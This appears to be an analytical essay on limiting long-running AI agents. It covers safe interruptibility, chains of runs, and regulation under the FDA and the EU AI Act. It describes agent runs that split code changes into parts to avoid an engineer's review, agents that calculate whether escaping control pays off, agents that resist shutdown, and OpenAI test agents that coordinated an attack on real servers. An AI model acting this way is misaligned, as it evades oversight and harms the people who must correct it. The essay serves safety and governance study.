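Q-learning updates its value estimates using the best available next action, even if a person then forces the agent to do something else. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, so forced stops lower its estimates. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, a course of action is worth 2 without interruptions and less than 1.75 if interruptions succeed at least half the time. An alternative that never leads to an interruption is worth 1.8. Sarsa learns to prefer the alternative, while Q-learning keeps to the original course. Sarsa can be fixed with a small change to its target, which replaces the forced action with the one the agent would have chosen.

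The proof has an awkward condition. If the button always worked, the agent might never explore some situations enough to learn about them. The button therefore has to fail some of the time, although less and less often. One schedule that satisfies the proof makes it work with probability

$$\theta_t = 1-\frac{c}{\ln t}$$

at step $t$, where $c$ is at most 1. With $c=1$, the button fails about 14% of the time after 1,000 steps and still fails 7% of the time after a million. A smaller $c$ makes it more reliable but slows exploration. This may be acceptable for a robot that is about to get wet, but not for an emergency stop.

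The results for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that the agent can always get from any situation to any other, which rules out permanent damage. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result for an idealised agent in a much larger class of environments, but do not settle whether policy-search methods can be made safe in the same way. These methods include the policy-gradient training that Farquhar and colleagues used for their language models. A language model may also have learned from its training text that people can switch it off, so it could tend to accept or avoid shutdown before anyone has interrupted it.

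Even if an agent does not resist interruption, somebody must be able to interrupt it promptly. OpenAI was slow to stop its tests, and Summer Yue had no stop button that worked from her phone.

### When short runs form a chain

The main objection to ending an agent's run is that somebody will start another. If the new run inherits the old one's notes, or a successor agent takes over its work, the separate runs may amount to one long run. OpenClaw already works this way. Each heartbeat starts a short run, and all the runs read and edit the same files.

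Suppose a company uses an agent to maintain its website in one-hour runs. Each run starts with an empty context and a file of notes from earlier runs. The company scores a run by whether it completes a repair within the hour, and an engineer must approve any change of more than 100 lines.

- In run 5, the agent submits a change of 300 lines, waits 50 minutes for approval and runs out of time. It writes down why.
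- In run 6, it reads the note, divides a similar change into four parts of 75 lines each, and finishes. It records this as the method that works.
- By run 50, every run uses the method, and the engineer hardly sees any changes.

No run benefited from anything that happened after its hour ended, and none planned to escape review in the long term. The chain of runs escaped review anyway, because the notes preserved whatever helped a run succeed. The time limit did not prevent this because it did not apply to the notes file, only to each run.

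The chain is more dangerous if an agent's goal also covers later runs. In the earlier calculation, an agent with a ten-day horizon would lose by spending three days on an escape. Now suppose its owner scores it on the total reward from 36 consecutive ten-day runs, and an escaped copy survives from one run to the next. Over 360 days, escape is worth 357 units and ordinary work about 97. Developers could create this incentive by accident if they trained each successor on whatever made the whole series successful.

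Agents might even care about other runs without being rewarded for it. *Open Problems with Myopia* suggests that an agent with a short horizon might cooperate with similar agents at other times because it expects them to reason as it does. The agent may also be unsure which step it is in. Suppose pressing a button gives an agent an immediate reward of 1 but gives every agent after step 1,000 a penalty of 10. An agent that cares only about the present step would refuse to press it if it thought there was more than a 10% chance that it was already past step 1,000. These are theoretical possibilities, but some of OpenAI's agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the results.

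The designs differ in how well they resist this objection:

| Design | What ends | What carries over | Does the agent's objective include later runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoMAI | The episode, before the door opens | Everything it has learned | No |
| MONA | The period over which training adds up rewards | Weights, and any memory the developer provides | Only through the overseer's approval |
| Bounded services | The task | Whatever developers build into the next version | Not for one service, but possibly for a connected group |
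| Safe interruptibility | Nothing, unless someone presses the button | Everything | Yes |

BoMAI resists it best because its objective excludes later episodes, even though its memory carries over into them. But a formal objective would not have prevented the drift in the website example, where no run had a long-term aim. To prevent that kind of drift, someone has to control what passes between runs.

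The simplest way to stop one run from influencing the next is to delete everything the agent saved, but this also removes the benefits of memory. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the memory that made a programming agent less safe also made it better at its work. A person or an independent program could instead approve each note before the next run can read it, which would keep more of those benefits. Developers also have to clear any storage that different agents share and monitor what enters the training data.

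Risk adds up over a chain of runs just as it does over a single long run, but unless the next run starts automatically, someone can inspect the work after each run and refuse to continue.

*Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) proposes basing rules on the sequences of actions that agents carry out autonomously. Under such rules, regulators could count a chain of runs with no human decision between them as one sequence, so a developer could not avoid the rules just by restarting the agent every hour.

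### Would limited agents lose the competition?

Even if these designs work, companies may not want them. BoMAI needs an operator in a locked room and cannot book a flight or monitor a server. A MONA agent misses good plans that its overseer does not understand. If a rival's agent can pursue profits for a year without these limits, a company that accepts them may lose business. Even a modest advantage might persuade most companies to switch to the long-term agent.

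One reply is that a long-term agent should be compared with people who have many short-term agents to help them. Managers can make the long-term plans and delegate the separate tasks to those agents. Drexler argues that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, and that the tasks in most practical work already have natural limits.

The eleven-day proof of Fermat's Last Theorem gives this reply some support, because the project consisted of many small tasks that a computer could check separately. But most work is harder to divide and check. In Vending-Bench, for instance, an agent may not be able to judge an order for some time, because the order can affect sales months later.

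The ban that Cohen, Kolt and colleagues propose would remove the competitive advantage of building the prohibited agents. But it would have to cover every country where a developer could obtain enough computing power, or developers who ignored it would gain that advantage.

### Limits in the agents of 2025 and 2026

The agents of 2025 and 2026 already have some limits, in the form of approval points, budgets and fixed ends. Most of these limits are simpler than any of these designs, and none changes what the agent is trying to achieve.

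Anthropic's Claude Code can ask for approval before each step, but experienced users often switch this off. Research systems such as Live-SWE-agent tend to have tighter limits on steps and cost. Each of OpenAI's agents in the hacking test also had a budget, but this did not limit the group, because the message board remained after the agents that wrote on it had stopped.

An OpenClaw agent has no planned end unless its owner chooses one. Its scheduled jobs and saved notes could expire after, say, 30 days unless the owner reviewed and renewed them. This would help more than a time limit on each run, which would make little difference because the runs are already short.

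## Rules for systems that keep learning: medical devices and the EU AI Act

Developers and owners can choose limits like these themselves, but for some products the law also restricts how far a system may change once people are using it. Product safety rules traditionally assume that a product stays the same after approval, so a significant change requires a new assessment. A system that keeps learning does not fit this assumption, so US medical device law and the EU's AI Act both let a manufacturer describe future changes in advance. This suits a patient monitor that retrains on new data, but it is much harder to apply to an agent that writes its own tools.

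### Locked and adaptive medical devices

A *locked* algorithm always gives the same result for the same input until the manufacturer releases a new version. An *adaptive* algorithm changes during use. For example, software that detects skin cancer might adjust itself as doctors confirm or reject its findings.

In the United States, a manufacturer generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. An adaptive device might make such a change every day. In April 2019, the FDA proposed the *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer describes its planned changes when it applies for authorisation. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. Congress added these plans to the law in December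 2022.

The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. It recommends the same three-part plan as the FDA's December 2024 version, which describes the parts in detail:

- The *description of modifications* lists a limited number of specific changes. It states how often they will happen, whether software or people will make them, and whether every device will receive them or only some, such as those in one hospital.
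- The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the standard for passing each test in advance.
- The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The test data should be new to the algorithm and generally come from different sites than the training data. The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will monitor updated devices and whether it has a plan for returning them to an earlier version.

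The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan will generally be selling the device illegally, and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the August version of the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new application.

### A useful surprise that falls outside the plan

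One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. Its plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the share of real emergencies it detects (its sensitivity) stays within a set margin of the original device's. If a retrained model passes the planned tests, the manufacturer can release it.

In a second scenario, the retrained model unexpectedly proves able to predict emergencies before they begin. This could save lives, but the manufacturer needs a new authorisation before it can claim this ability, because the plan included no way to test such predictions. An open-ended system is meant to develop unexpected abilities, so under a plan of this kind its manufacturer would repeatedly need new authorisations from the FDA.

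Comparing each update with the original device, rather than with the previous version, also matters for a system that changes many times. Suppose the original detects 95% of emergencies and the allowed drop is one percentage point. If each update only had to come within a point of the previous version, sensitivity could fall to 85% after ten updates, all of which would have passed. Requiring each update to come within a point of the original keeps sensitivity at 94% or higher, apart from errors in measurement. The same safeguard could limit drift in long-running agents.

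Even if each update is compared with the original, frequent updates make it more likely that a substandard one will eventually pass. Suppose a test has a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing an update that is slightly below standard. If ten such updates are tested and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 22%. With 100 such updates, it is 92%. A manufacturer that retrains its model once a year may never produce that many substandard updates, but a device that retrains itself every day could do so within months. Reusing the same test data makes this worse, because some updates will pass by happening to suit those data.

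The FDA places devices on a range from locked to continuously adaptive, and describes one that changes once a year or less as "primarily 'locked'". It will consider plans for automatic changes, but says they add complexity and suggests setting clear boundaries on them. In its examples of the patient monitor, the skin-cancer software and a program that recommends ventilator settings, the manufacturer makes an occasional update and tests it before release. These examples are hypothetical, so they show what kind of change the FDA had in mind but not how manufacturers use their plans.

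### What the EU AI Act requires of systems that learn

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and law enforcement, and AI in some products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Three of the Act's articles are especially relevant to systems that keep learning.

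Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis from a Brussels think tank, explains that this means a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The 2024 wording, given on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, makes an exception for changes to a system that continues to learn after release, if its provider determined those changes in advance and documented them. Amendments in 2026 changed other parts of Article 43, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) does not list this exception among the main changes.

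The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". This description fits a system that gets better at the same job, but it fits less well for an agent that gives itself new functions.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a learning system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. The refund-granting agent in Shao and colleagues' simulation was in such a loop.

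Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure. It does not require a person to review every action, so it does not rule out long unsupervised runs. A stop button helps only if someone uses it in time, and OpenAI was slow to stop its tests in July 2026 even after a security alert.

The EU system gives manufacturers more freedom over planned changes than the American one. The FDA has to approve a change plan before anyone can use it, whereas for most of the purposes in Annex III, the provider does the assessment without an outside body. The provider can therefore decide which future changes to include and judge whether they are acceptable, although national authorities can investigate later. CERRE notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define this first assessment.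 A very broad plan could make the exception cover almost anything, unless regulators insist on specific changes as the FDA does.

### Which EU rules apply now

None of these three requirements applies to high-risk systems yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards companies need were late, as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the delay did not affect the Act's existing prohibitions or its duties for general-purpose models.

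| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Existing prohibitions and duties for general-purpose models | Already apply |
| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems for purposes in Annex III | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in products with their own safety laws | 2 August 2028 |

Even after December 2027, the rules will cover most older Annex III systems only if someone substantially modifies them, according to Orrick. An older agent's changes to itself might bring it under the Act, because the exception for planned learning depends on an initial assessment that the agent may never have had. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

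The Act also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE says this boundary needs clarification. OpenAI's hacking test shows why. It began in sandboxes but reached real servers, and some of its agents used a model that was already publicly available.

### Which of an agent's changes could a plan cover?

Neither scheme was designed for an agent that can change its model, memory, tools and workflow. A plan could cover some of these changes much more easily than others:

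| Part | What a plan could specify | What would be hard to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Retraining on new data of the same kind, followed by fixed tests | Side effects nobody thought to test for, such as fewer refusals |
| Memory | Which kinds of notes the agent may save, and for how long | What the agent will conclude from them |
| Tools | What a new tool may access, and which tests it must pass | What the agent will invent |
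| Workflow | A choice among sequences of steps that people have already tested | A new sequence designed by the agent |

For tools and memory, the plan would mostly have to describe limits on the changes, because nobody knows in advance what they will be. It might allow a new tool to read a calendar but not send messages, and require the tool to pass a security scan before the agent uses it. This would be sensible, but it may not satisfy the FDA, which wants specific modifications that a manufacturer can test. A tool can also pass a general scan and still be unsafe for a particular task, like the anonymising tool that an agent reused on medical records in Shao and colleagues' experiments.

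A plan cannot list every change to an open-ended agent in advance, because a regulator who approves the plan and then stops watching has a frozen model of the agent and cannot predict its later changes. A limit on the kinds of action the agent may take can still hold, as it does for a Go program, but only if software can enforce that limit on an agent with access to a real computer.

Many agents have no approved version to compare later versions with, because a general-purpose assistant is usually not a high-risk system and so has never had a conformity assessment. CERRE points out that an agent connected to a company's systems might start doing high-risk work by itself. For example, an office assistant asked to reduce a manager's workload might begin ranking job applicants. Under the Act, a company takes on a provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one. In this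 example, nobody decided to change the purpose, and it is unclear who would be responsible.

Change can also build up through updates that are each too small to require a new assessment. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether these updates together amount to a substantial modification. It also warns about the burden on companies and wants routine updates to remain exempt. Several companies, including Apple and Microsoft, supported or contributed to the series that includes this analysis, though the analysis says its views are the author's own. For an agent that edits its memory many times a day, a periodic check seems more practical than a new assessment after every edit, as long as the check compares the agent with the version people originally tested.

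Even an agent that has not changed may need retesting. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how sensitive its alarms should be afterwards. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. The second system now receives inputs that differ from those it was tested on, so its alarms may become less reliable even though it has not changed. The same could happen to an agent that relies on another agent's notes or tools.

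### Gains that come from outside the model

Much regulation of advanced AI concentrates on the model, which developers test for dangerous abilities before release. *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026), by Arthur Goemans and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that this approach is becoming less effective because a system can gain abilities after the tests even if its model stays the same. This can happen when the system uses more computation to answer each question, when it gets better tools and instructions, or when users give it access to restricted data and equipment.

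For instance, a method that combines many attempts at an answer let the small model Qwen3-4B match larger reasoning models such as o3-mini. Google's Big Sleep, a language model with tools for reading and debugging code, found a previously unknown security flaw. Such improvements are often cheap, and once someone publishes a successful method, others can copy it. An agent that writes its own tools could make such improvements without an outside developer. Goemans and colleagues also warn that a model that keeps learning could lose its safety training by accident or because someone deliberately gives it harmful data.

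The underlying model may still set the main limit on what a system can do. Some evidence for this is that a simple agent with a newer model later far outscored the best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine. But changes outside the model can still matter a great deal for safety. Shao and colleagues found that a programming agent refused less often after they gave it a memory and a new prompt, and a safety test of the model alone would have missed this.

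Goemans and colleagues want developers to keep evaluating their models after release. They also want companies that build much more capable systems on top of those models to run their own safety tests, but acknowledge that those companies would be hard to identify among so many. Personal agents make this even harder. If an OpenClaw agent writes itself a powerful new tool, the only person in a position to test the result may be an owner with no technical training.

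They also propose rules for agents themselves, such as limits on what an agent can access, unique identifiers that show which agent did what, and standard ways for agents to communicate. These are proposals for further research, and many practical details are unresolved. But developers could limit access before a run begins, without predicting which tools the agent will write. The limits would also have to cover services that agents share, such as the one OpenAI's agents used to organise their attack.
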